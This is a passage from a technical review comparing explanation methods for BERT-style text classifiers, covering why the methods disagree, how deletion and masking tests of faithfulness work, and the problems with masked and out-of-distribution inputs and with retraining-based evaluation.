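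Jukić and colleagues defend that last assumption by arguing that a single trained model can have only one true importance ranking for a prediction, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. The argument holds only if both methods are meant to measure the same quantity. In the toy function F(g, n) = 2g − 0.5n − 3gn, removing "good" from "not good" raises the logit by 1, while adding "good" raises it by 0.5 on average over the two orders in which the words can be added. Both numbers are exact, and nothing in F makes one of them the true importance of "good".

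Kamp and colleagues (2024) make a more modest case for agreement. They argue that scientists trust a finding more when different procedures reproduce it, so a method that disagrees with most others is more likely to be unfaithful. They therefore suspect that gradient × input and Integrated Gradients are unfaithful, because under one cut-off these agreed with other methods no better than with their own shuffled scores. But they concede that some methods agree by design. LIME and Partition SHAP both hide tokens and record the classifier's output, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. If hiding tokens makes the classifier behave strangely, this will affect both methods' scores.

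Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people judge which explanations match their intuition about the task. This may help users choose a convincing explanation, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### One function, several questions

The scores for "not good" in F show how much disagreement the definitions alone can cause.

| Method and setting | What the score measures | "good" | "not" |
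|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Effect of removing the word from the full text | −1 | −3.5 |
| LIME, default kernel, each text once | Coefficient fitted mainly to nearly complete texts | −1 | −3.5 |
| LIME, equal weights | Coefficient fitted to all four texts equally | +0.5 | −2 |
| SHAP | Average effect of adding the word, over all orders | +0.5 | −2 |
| Saliency | Size of the slope at the full text | 1 | 3.5 |
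| Gradient × input | Slope at the full text times the input | −1 | −3.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, empty reference | Share of the change from the empty text | +0.5 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference "not" | Share of the change from "not" | −1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference "good" | Share of the change from "good" | 0 | −3.5 |
| DeepLIFT, product split equally | Share of the change from the empty text | +0.5 | −2 |
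| DeepLIFT, ordinary gradient for the product | A mixture of whole changes and slopes | −1 | −3.5 |

F has no attention layer, so attention has no score here. "Good" scores −1 when a method measures its effect in the text as it stands, and +0.5 when the method averages that effect over texts with and without "not". The name of a method does not always determine which score it gives. LIME can give either score depending on its kernel, and DeepLIFT can give either depending on how the software handles multiplication.

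*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* explains the pattern by treating eight methods as linear approximations of the model. The methods differ in the set of altered inputs, or neighbourhood, over which the approximation has to be good, and in whether it has to match the model's outputs or its slopes. LIME and KernelSHAP match outputs on texts with features switched on or off, but weight these texts differently. Saliency matches slopes on the input plus a vanishingly small amount of random noise. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference matches slopes on copies of the input scaled by every factor from 0 to 1, while Gradient × input uses only factors just below 1.

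Some methods disagree even when the model is linear. For f = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ at the input (1, 10), saliency returns the weights, 2 and 0.5, so x₁ ranks first. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients from zero, and LIME and SHAP with zero as the missing value all return the weights multiplied by the inputs, 2 and 5, so x₂ ranks first. The rankings differ because saliency measures how sensitive the output is to each input, while the other methods measure how much each input contributes to the output, and not because of interactions or approximation error.

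Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem for models that no linear function can match exactly. For such a model, the smallest worst-case error that a linear function can achieve over all inputs is above zero. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least this large. For F, the smallest worst-case error is 0.75, which LIME achieves with equal weights. The leave-one-out scores fit three of the four texts perfectly but have a much larger error on the empty one.

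They illustrated the theorem with neural networks trained on tabular health and credit data. When they replaced unimportant features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients were among the best at identifying features that could change without affecting the prediction. When they added small amounts of noise instead, saliency was among the best. They did not test text, and the framework does not cover DeepLIFT or attention. It also doesn't specify which neighbourhood a user should choose. For someone who wants to edit a review, texts with one or two words removed are more relevant than scaled embeddings.

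### Settings, units and noise

Different definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement on DistilBERT. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP aim at the same Shapley values, so a correlation of 0.04 on SST-2 means at least one of them approximates those values badly. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP are even more alike. With a single [PAD] reference, both average gradients between the reference and the text, but Grad-SHAP picks its points at random and adds a little noise to the input. Their correlation of 0.39 to 0.55 on DistilBERT suggests how much approximation alone can change a full ranking. We shouldn't expect methods with different definitions to agree better than that under the same conditions.

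Users can estimate this limit by running a method that relies on random sampling twice with different seeds. If two LIME runs on the same review have a tau of 0.4, a tau of 0.3 between LIME and SHAP is little evidence that the methods themselves differ. More computation reduces sampling error, but it cannot remove disagreement that arises because the methods define importance differently.

Settings are harder to classify, because some of them change what a method measures. The reference input for Integrated Gradients and the kernel width for LIME both have this effect, as the table for F shows. Other settings only affect how people report the scores. In F, saliency ranks "not" above "good", while SHAP's signed scores rank "good" above "not", so their tau is −1. Ranking SHAP's scores by absolute size changes tau to 1. Comparing signed scores with attention weights, which are never negative,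 causes the same problem.

Scoring tokens instead of words can also reverse a ranking. If a method gives each of the four pieces of "embeddings" a score of 0.2 and gives "film" 0.3, "film" is the most important token, but "embeddings" is the most important word if its scores are added, with a total of 0.8. A study that compares this method with whole-word LIME has to combine the pieces' scores first, and the result depends on whether it adds them, averages them or takes the largest.

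The units of text being scored may have had a large effect on agreement in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which used RoBERTa for English posts and XLM-RoBERTa for posts that mix Hindi and English. The tau between attention and gradient × input was about 0.45, but LIME's correlations with the other methods were near zero or negative. Qureshi and colleagues attribute this to LIME's whole-word scores, which often missed parts of compound slurs that the other methods had marked. Sampling noise is another possible cause, because LIME used only 128 altered copies of each text. Integrated Gradients used only 15 steps, which may have added approximation error. These results therefore don't show that LIME and gradient methods inherently disagree about hate speech.

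Sarpong and Commey recommend matching the output, token units and references, and checking the approximation error, before interpreting a disagreement. They argue that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This applies to the two scores for "good" in F, but not to a LIME score that changes with the random seed, which is a poor estimate of what LIME is supposed to compute.

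### Similar models, different explanations

A single method can also give different explanations for two classifiers that look interchangeable. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compared pairs of classifiers that had the same pre-trained encoder, training data and training schedule, and differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top of the encoder. The two classifiers in a pair gave the same label to the vast majority of texts, and the comparison used only those texts.

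The experiments covered BERT, RoBERTa and their distilled versions on four datasets: financial headlines, SST-2, IMDb and short biographies. The table shows the Jaccard index for the top 25% of tokens, averaged over all 16 combinations of model and dataset. The last column compares a trained classifier with one whose top layers had random, untrained weights. Two random selections of 25% of the tokens would score about 0.14.

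| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained top layers |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

An index of 0.56 means the two classifiers shared about 72% of their top tokens under Integrated Gradients. For RoBERTa on the financial headlines, the index was only 0.35. The paper treats these differences as a failure of implementation invariance. But two classifiers can give the same labels with different logits, and they can respond differently to partly masked texts or to points between the reference and the text. Integrated Gradients is guaranteed to give identical scores only if the outputs match for every possible input. The different explanations may therefore accurately describe two different models.

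In the last column, saliency's top tokens for a trained classifier overlapped as much with those for a classifier with untrained top layers as with those for another trained classifier. Since the untrained version kept the pre-trained encoder, saliency may mainly reflect which tokens the encoder responds to, with little influence from the classification task. KernelSHAP's overlap differed clearly between the two cases.

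Redundancy in the text is one likely reason for the differences between trained classifiers. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", one classifier can rely on the first word and another on the second, and both will label the review correctly. Redundancy may also explain the surprising finding by Jukić and colleagues that methods agree less on easier reviews. On SST-2, the average Pearson correlation between methods was 0.24 for reviews that the model had classified correctly throughout training, and 0.36 for reviews on which its predictions had varied. Jukić and colleagues suggest that easy reviews contain so much evidence that small changes hardly affect the output, which makes gradients a poor guide to which words matter.

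Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with better agreement in the medical categories that DeBERTa classified well and worse in a vague category for general conditions. Both results can be true, because one compares individual examples after fine-tuning and the other compares whole categories for a model with no training on the task. But together they mean a user can't take agreement between methods as a sign that the classifier is confident, or the reverse.

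Training can also change how much the methods agree. Jukić and colleagues added a penalty that kept each token's final vector close to its original embedding. On SST-2, this raised the average Pearson correlation between methods on DistilBERT from 0.28 to 0.60, while the F1 score fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Because the penalty keeps each vector closer to its own word, the result supports the idea that mixing information between tokens causes some of the disagreement. The penalty helps only people who can retrain their classifier, and the explanations then describe the retrained model.

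## Which methods pick words whose removal changes the prediction

A deletion test checks an explanation method against the classifier's own behaviour, which comparing methods with one another can't do. The test masks or removes the tokens that the method ranks highest and measures how far the prediction score or accuracy falls. A large fall suggests that the method found words the classifier uses, although part of the fall may be due to the masked text being unnatural. LIME, SHAP and gradient norms have each come first in at least one such test on BERT-type classifiers.

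### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and masking curves

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out two versions of the test that many later studies use. Let p be the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text x, and let r be the set of top-ranked tokens. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r),$$

where x∖r is the text without those tokens and p(r) is the probability when only those tokens remain. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the tokens hurts the prediction. Low sufficiency is good because it means that the tokens alone almost reproduce the prediction.

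The result depends on how many tokens r contains. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, instead draw a masking curve. They mask 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, most important first, and compute the area under the curve of the model's F1 score. A smaller area is better because the score falls sooner. (Their formula is written for the drop in performance, but their results treat lower areas as better, which fits the curve of remaining performance.)

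The toy function F gives "not good" a probability of 0.82 for the negative class. The input has only two words, so the measures are easy to calculate. The curve uses probability instead of F1.

| Word ranked first | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Probability with 0, 1 and 2 words masked | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.82, 0.12, 0.50 | 0.39 |
| "good" | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.82, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.64 |

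All three measures favour ranking "not" first, but they can conflict. In the earlier review that contains both "superb" and "excellent", either word is enough for an output of 1. If r is "superb" alone, sufficiency is 0, the best possible result, because "superb" supports the prediction by itself. Comprehensiveness is also 0, which is a failure, because "excellent" still supports the prediction after "superb" is removed.

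*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds a third criterion, infidelity, which measures how well the scores predict changes in the model's output. Infidelity depends on the sizes of the scores, whereas the deletion test uses only their order. Sarpong and Commey list another measure, the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output. Methods that satisfy completeness, such as Integrated Gradients, pass this test automatically.

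The names of the two measures also need checking, because *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), which studies BERT and ModernBERT, swaps their usual definitions. It describes "sufficiency" as the change after removing the top tokens, which is usually called "comprehensiveness".

### Two early comparisons with opposite results

ERASER contains seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. On five of them, DeYoung and colleagues tested LIME, gradients and attention with a classifier that passes BERT's output through a BiLSTM and a single attention layer. The attention scores come from that added layer, not from BERT's own heads. Each cell lists comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

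| Dataset | LIME | Gradient | Attention | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.19, 0.09 | 0.14, 0.11 | 0.13, 0.10 | 0.06, 0.33 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.21, 0.01 | 0.06, 0.14 | 0.04, 0.12 | 0.03, 0.12 |
| MultiRC (reading questions) | 0.21, −0.08 | 0.08, 0.06 | 0.04, 0.05 | 0.03, 0.08 |
| CoS-E (common sense) | 0.22, 0.14 | 0.12, 0.23 | 0.08, 0.22 | 0.07, 0.22 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.44, 0.39 | 0.18, 0.47 | 0.11, 0.58 | 0.08, 0.49 |

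LIME scored best on both measures on every dataset. Attention was barely better than a random order except on film reviews, yet it agreed best with the human markings on three of the five datasets. One would expect this pattern from scores that are plausible but not very faithful. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites ERASER as a reason to use LIME and KernelSHAP rather than attention, although DeYoung and colleagues didn't test any version of SHAP.

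Atanasova and colleagues ran the first broad comparison, with three datasets and three kinds of network: BERT, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM. They trained each network five times from different random seeds. Their datasets were e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets labelled by sentiment. They measured five properties:

- agreement with words that people had marked
- faithfulness, from the masking curve
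- how well the scores predict the model's confidence
- whether models with similar internal activations get similar explanations
- whether texts with similar internal activations get similar explanations

The table gives BERT's results. The first three columns of numbers average all five properties after rescaling them to a 0–1 range, so higher is better. The last three give only the area under the masking curve, where lower is better. "Occlusion" is leave-one-out with zero as the replacement.

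| Method | e-SNLI, average | Film reviews, average | Tweets, average | e-SNLI, area | Film reviews, area | Tweets, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Saliency, L2 norm | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Saliency, mean | 0.772 | 0.671 | 0.707 | 38.0 | 49.3 | 39.2 |
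| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

A method's average score across the five properties is a poor guide to its faithfulness. LIME has the highest average on e-SNLI, but gradient × input with the L2 norm beats it on the masking curve and on agreement with people (0.624 to 0.465). LIME's lead therefore comes from the other three properties. On film reviews, random scores have a higher average than Shapley sampling or occlusion.

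Gradient norms clearly did best on the masking curve for e-SNLI and the tweets, and they also did well on the CNN and the LSTM. On film reviews, no method clearly beat random scores. Saliency's area was 49.1, with a standard deviation of 9.2 across the five BERTs, against 49.3 for random scores. LIME's results varied widely even on e-SNLI, with a standard deviation of 10.8, compared with 2.3 for gradient × input with the L2 norm. Shapley sampling and random scores have the same area and standard deviation on e-SNLI to two decimals, which suggests a copying error.

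Atanasova and colleagues didn't test Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or attention. Their conclusion that gradient-based explanations perform best therefore applies only to saliency, gradient × input and guided backpropagation (a variant that discards negative gradients), and only when users combine the coordinates suitably.

### Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and attention

In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) tested some of the missing methods on BERT and RoBERTa, using film-review sentences, voice-assistant commands and newsgroup posts. They replaced the top-ranked words with [PAD]. They also asked GPT-4 to rank the words by how much each supports the label. The table gives comprehensiveness and then sufficiency on 89 newsgroup posts for BERT and 78 for RoBERTa.

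| Ranking | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.89, −0.06 | 0.84, −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.69, 0.14 | 0.57, 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58, 0.31 | 0.57, 0.34 |
| Raw attention | 0.44, 0.42 | 0.20, 0.63 |
| Gradient × input | 0.27, 0.56 | 0.23, 0.52 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.22, 0.61 | 0.22, 0.52 |
| Attention rollout | 0.13, 0.68 | 0.12, 0.65 |

Shapley values also scored best on the film sentences and roughly tied with LIME on the voice commands. Lu and Ma conclude that an explanation can be both faithful and plausible. GPT-4's result shows that a sensible guess can pass a deletion test on short texts with obvious clue words. GPT-4 ranked the words from its own understanding of the text and the label, without access to the classifier's internals, yet it beat four methods that use the classifier's gradients or attention.

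Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, got similar results with three BERT classifiers, for SST-2, IMDb and news topics. They ranked tokens by absolute score and replaced them with a mask token. SHAP and directly computed Shapley values consistently did well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, while attention weights alone did much worse.

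One of the paper's own methods did about as well as SHAP, after allowing for uncertainty. It takes gradient-weighted attention with negative gradients set to zero, averages it over all heads and layers, and computes Shapley values from the [CLS] row. The payoff is a sum of one term per token, so each token's Shapley value equals its own term and the Shapley step adds nothing. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass, which makes it useful to people who can't run the many model calls SHAP needs.

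In *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (July 2026), Firmawan and Darnoto compared SHAP with the last layer's [CLS] attention, averaged over heads. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa on IMDb reviews and on Twitter posts labelled for hate speech. For 200 texts from each dataset, they masked the one, three or five tokens that each method ranked highest and measured the average change in the model's confidence. Masking SHAP's tokens changed confidence more in all 24 comparisons. With BERT and five masked tokens, confidence changed by 42.7 percentage points for SHAP and 28.4 for attention on the reviews, and by 33.8 and 21.3 on the posts.

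These results are impressively consistent, but the study has no random baseline, so we can't tell whether attention was better than chance. We also learn little about how well the two methods explain a "hate speech" label. Only 5.8% of the posts are hate speech, so a random sample of 200 contains about 12. The classifier presumably predicts "not hate" for most of the others, and perhaps no particular words support that prediction. Firmawan and Darnoto attribute the smaller changes on the posts to slang and context-dependent language, but the class imbalance could also explain them.

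They also report a "cross-domain consistency" of 0.61 for SHAP and 0.44 for attention on BERT. They define it as the correlation between SHAP's ranking and attention's ranking. That should give one number for the pair, not one for each method, so it is unclear what the two figures mean.

### Other measures in the 2025 comparisons

Dhaini and colleagues' EvalxNLP comparison on film reviews, which found SHAP to be the most plausible method, used four measures of faithfulness. Two of them, the area under the masking curve and feature attribution dropping, measure how steeply performance falls as the top tokens are removed. The other two are "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which randomly drop parts of each token's embedding according to its score instead of removing whole tokens. The comparison did not include attention. Its eight methods were saliency, gradient × input,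 Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation, LIME, Partition SHAP and a version of SHAP that includes interactions.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025) compared LIME, SHAP, gradient × input, LRP, attention weights and Grad-CAM, a gradient method from image recognition. They did not run a deletion test. They used IMDb reviews and tweets to test five encoders, ranging from TinyBERT, with 14.5 million parameters, to DeBERTa-xlarge. The next table shows which method scored best on each measure in the two studies.

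| Study | Measure | Property | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhaini and colleagues | Soft comprehensiveness | Faithfulness | Saliency |
| | Soft sufficiency | Faithfulness | Saliency |
| | Area under the masking curve | Faithfulness | LIME |
| | Feature attribution dropping | Faithfulness | DeepLIFT |
| | Three measures of overlap with human markings | Plausibility | SHAP |
| | Complexity and sparseness | Simplicity | Integrated Gradients |
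| Mersha and colleagues | Agreement with human rankings | Plausibility | LIME, except LRP for BERT-base on tweets |
| | Change in scores after small edits to the text | Stability | Attention |
| | Match between differences in scores and differences in attention | Consistency | Attention |
| | Difference between the scores for different classes | Contrast | LRP, except LIME for BERT-base |

The four faithfulness measures in EvalxNLP produce conflicting rankings. DeepLIFT came first on feature attribution dropping but seventh of eight on the masking curve, while saliency came first on both soft measures and last on feature attribution dropping. Dhaini and colleagues write that DeepLIFT had the best soft scores, but their own table shows that saliency did. The areas under the masking curve range only from 0.488 to 0.515, and without a random baseline it is unclear whether these differences are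 meaningful.

Saliency had the highest soft comprehensiveness, 0.251, but this may also be partly an artefact of how evenly its scores are spread. If many tokens have fairly high scores, the procedure drops more of the text, so the prediction changes more. Saliency and SHAP with interactions had by far the most evenly spread scores and the two highest values for soft comprehensiveness.

Two of Mersha and colleagues' measures favour attention by construction. To measure consistency, they check whether two models with similar attention weights also get similar explanations. When the explanation is the attention weights, this compares attention with itself, which is why attention scores 0.9999 in every case. Their stability measure subtracts one set of scores from another, so a method with small scores, such as attention, will look stable. In a text of 200 tokens, the average attention weight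 is only 0.005.

An overall score averages the four measures, and LIME ranks first on it in nine of ten cases. Some of the listed scores don't match the average of their four results. For Grad-CAM with BERT-large on IMDb, the results average 0.24, but the overall table lists 0.69. Even a correct average would not show that LIME is faithful, since none of the four measures tests how the prediction changes when the highlighted words are removed.

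Some studies use "faithfulness" to mean something closer to plausibility. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compares SHAP, Integrated Gradients and attention rollout on DistilBERT. It takes no measurements and judges an explanation faithful if the highlighted tokens "plausibly influence" the prediction.

### Where the rankings conflict

The main contradictions are as follows.

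| Question | One result | Contrary result | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is LIME better than gradients on e-SNLI? | Yes: DeYoung and colleagues | No, if one uses norms: Atanasova and colleagues | Different classifiers, outputs and ways of combining slopes |
| Do Shapley values find the important words in short texts? | Best of six methods on SST-2: Lu and Ma | Little better than random on tweets: Atanasova and colleagues | Number of samples, replacement token |
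| Is gradient × input any good? | Best on e-SNLI and tweets, with the L2 norm: Atanasova and colleagues | Far behind LIME: Lu and Ma | Norm or signed sum |
| Is SHAP faithful on film reviews? | Among the best: Eggen and colleagues | Last of eight on the masking curve: Dhaini and colleagues | Different models and masking steps |
| Does LIME agree with people on film reviews? | 0.70, first of six: Mersha and colleagues | 0.13, below gradient norms: Atanasova and colleagues | Different annotations |

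The choice between norm and mean has the clearest effect, because Atanasova and colleagues varied only that choice. On e-SNLI, gradient × input had an area of 37.1 with the L2 norm and 57.0 with the mean, which is slightly worse than random. The mean version is the usual dot product divided by 768, and LayerNorm can reduce it to almost zero. Atanasova and colleagues suggest more simply that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. Lu and Ma ranked words from most positive to most negative, which requires a signed score, so they presumably used a sum as well. The two studies may therefore agree about the dot product and appear to disagree only because the L2-norm version is also called gradient × input.

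For saliency, the mean did as well as the norm, which seems to conflict with the proof that BERT's mean gradient is zero. The software probably took absolute values before averaging, which gives the L1 norm divided by 768.

Ranking words by signed score gives SHAP and LIME an advantage over attention and saliency, which have no sign. Suppose the logit for "positive" is 2 + c − 1.5d, where c and d are 1 if "charming" and "dull" are present. With both words, the probability is 0.82. Ranking by signed score masks "charming" first, and the probability falls to 0.62. Ranking by absolute score masks "dull" first, and the probability rises to 0.95, so comprehensiveness is −0.13. Lu and Ma's design allows this advantage. Eggen and colleagues' design removes it, and SHAP still did well there. Firmawan and Darnoto measure the absolute change in confidence, so they would count the rise of 0.13 in SHAP's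 favour.

The number of samples could explain part of the conflicting results for Shapley values. Lu and Ma's film sentences average seven words, and a seven-word sentence has only 128 subsets, few enough to compute the values exactly. Atanasova and colleagues used a fixed number of random samples on tweets of about 20 tokens and reviews of about 835. But Shapley values also did best on Lu and Ma's newsgroup posts, which average 24 words, so length alone can't explain the difference.

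A mismatch in how words are replaced may be a further cause. Occlusion is a form of leave-one-out, so it should do well on a deletion test, but on e-SNLI its area was 55.2, close to the 56.1 for random scores. Atanasova and colleagues computed occlusion with zero as the replacement, then ran the test with a mask token. If BERT responds differently to the two, a word that matters under one replacement may not matter under the other. Redundant words could also hurt occlusion, as they do any form of leave-one-out.

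The conflict over LIME on e-SNLI is harder to resolve. DeYoung and colleagues measured the probability of the predicted class and removed at most half the tokens, while Atanasova and colleagues measured F1 against the correct labels and masked as many as all the tokens. The classifiers also differed, and DeYoung and colleagues don't say how they combined the gradient's coordinates. If they used a signed mean, their gradient scores would have been much weaker than scores computed with a norm.

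The test is less informative on long texts. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, so masking the top-ranked 10% of a long review removes about 51 of them. Two methods that disagree about the top five words may both have removed all of these words by the first step, in which case the curve doesn't show the disagreement. LIME also has to estimate many more coefficients on long texts. Its lead over gradients in ERASER was smallest on film reviews, where LIME scored 0.19 and gradients 0.14, even though ERASER's averages start with the top 1% of tokens.

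Mersha and colleagues' high plausibility score for LIME remains unexplained. Their annotators ranked the most important words, and a method earned credit only for giving a word the same rank. Atanasova and colleagues required only that a method rank marked words above unmarked ones. The stricter rule should lower scores, but LIME's score on film reviews was more than five times as high in Mersha and colleagues' study.

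## Whether masking words is a fair test of an explanation

A deletion test assumes that the predicted probability falls because the classifier has lost evidence. But half-masked text is out-of-distribution for a fine-tuned BERT, meaning unlike the data it was trained on, so its output may be arbitrary. A fall may then reflect the unusual input as much as the loss of an important word.

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) use an example from a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". They removed words in order of Integrated Gradients score, starting with "beautiful", "images" and "solemn". The table shows the probability of "positive" in percent.

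| Words removed | Replaced with [UNK], the "unknown" token | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| 1 | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| 3 | 71.7 | 88.0 |
| 4 | 86.0 | 94.2 |
| 5 | 94.8 | 94.6 |

The probability of "positive" falls as the top three words disappear, then rises again. At the end only "words" is left, which expresses no opinion, yet the classifier still gives "positive" a probability of about 95%. The last part of the curve therefore reflects the classifier's default answer for nearly empty texts, which has little to do with the quality of the explanation.

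### The same objection to LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP run the classifier on the same kind of text. By default, LIME removes about half the words from a copy on average, and SHAP measures every score relative to the output for a fully hidden text. In the toy function F, that output is 0, and the Shapley values are +0.5 for "good" and −2 for "not". If a classifier matched F on the other three texts but gave the empty text a logit of 2, the values would become −0.5 for "good" and −3 for "not", so "good" would change sign because of one arbitrary output. The leave-one-out scores would stay the same because that method doesn't use the empty text here.

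Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, describe an extreme case in which someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with [MASK]. Every explanation depends on the model's output for a lone [MASK], which never occurred in the training data. That output comes largely from the random starting weights and the training settings. People would misread these explanations because they expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

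Deletion tests also favour methods that themselves mask words. If the test masks one token, leave-one-out with the same replacement picks the best token by definition. One of the three main criticisms of such tests listed in *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) is that they are themselves attribution methods, so they may reward similarity to their own method instead of faithfulness. The advantage seems to depend on using the same replacement, because leave-one-out did poorly when Atanasova and colleagues computed it with zeros and tested it with mask tokens.

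### What to put in place of a missing word

Hase and colleagues compared five stand-ins for removed tokens on SNLI and SST-2, using ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models for each dataset. They chose 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and removed the same ones when testing each stand-in. They therefore took a larger fall in accuracy as a sign that the stand-in itself disturbed the classifier.

| Stand-in | What the classifier receives | Accuracy |
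|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The full text, but no token can attend to the hidden ones | One of the two best |
| [MASK] | The token that marks hidden words in pre-training | One of the two best |
| Deletion | A shorter text | Up to 4.7 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | Zeros instead of the token's embedding | Up to 10.5 points below [MASK] (BERT, SST-2) |
| Averaging over likely words | Complete texts in which a language model has filled the gaps | Often more than 10 points below the best |

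The last result is surprising because filled-in texts look the most natural. But a language model may well complete "The film was ___" with "good" when the original word was "bad". The classifier then labels a normal sentence with a different meaning, so its accuracy falls even though the input isn't out of distribution. Accuracy is a fairer measure for the other four stand-ins, which remove information without adding any.

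The comparison leaves out [UNK] and [PAD]. BERT's tokenizer can split most rare words into known pieces, so [UNK] seldom appears in fine-tuning. Lu and Ma replaced words with [PAD]. If the usual attention mask hides [PAD], this is the same as the first row of the table. If not, BERT receives an unfamiliar token.

Recent studies still remove words in different ways. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) replaces them with [MASK], while *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace characters. BERT's standard tokenizer would discard whitespace, so for BERT this would amount to deleting the words. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to the removed tokens and stops after removing 20% of the text, which avoids the nearly empty inputs where the film-review example went wrong.

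### Retraining on masked text

If masked text is unfamiliar to the classifier, one remedy is to train a new model on it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), for image classifiers. ROAR removes the features an explanation ranks highest from all the data, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. The new model has learned from inputs with the same kind of gaps, so a large fall in accuracy suggests that the removed features contained information that the remaining ones lack.

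Redundant words can make ROAR's results misleading. ROAR masks the words that an explanation marks as important, retrains the model and checks whether accuracy falls. If a method marks only "superb" in a review that also contains "excellent", the retrained model can learn from "excellent", and its accuracy stays high even if the original model relied on "superb". *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes Recursive ROAR, which masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains, computes new scores with the new model, masks the next 10% and so on. Once "superb" is masked, a faithful method should mark "excellent". On an artificial problem with four mutually redundant features among 16, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal removal order, but ordinary ROAR didn't.

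They applied it to RoBERTa on eight datasets. The scores below compare each method's performance curve with the curve for random masking. A score of 0 means the method is no better than random masking, and 100 means the first step removes everything useful. The three bAbI tasks are artificial question-answering problems.

| Dataset | Saliency, L2 norm | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
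| SST | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Anemia | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

Integrated Gradients did best on sentiment and SNLI but worst on all three bAbI tasks, despite needing about 50 times as much computation as saliency. Its bAbI-3 result is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −77 to −10. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no method is best in general, so users have to measure faithfulness for their own model and task.

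Few users would have enough compute to do that with ROAR. Testing one method on one dataset takes 45 extra training runs if words are removed in steps of 10% up to 90%, with five random seeds. Each step also requires scores for the whole training set, which rules out slow methods. Leemann and colleagues measured 11.6 seconds per text for SHAP. At that speed, scoring the 549,367 training texts of SNLI once would take 74 days.

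The retrained models also differ from the one that needs explaining. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures an architecture on a task and can't evaluate a specific classifier. The masks can also reveal the label. If a method marks "bad" as evidence for "negative", the masking removes "bad" from the negative reviews. Any "bad" that remains now indicates a positive review, and the new model can learn this. This leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), a later critique, describes the choice of metric as still contentious.

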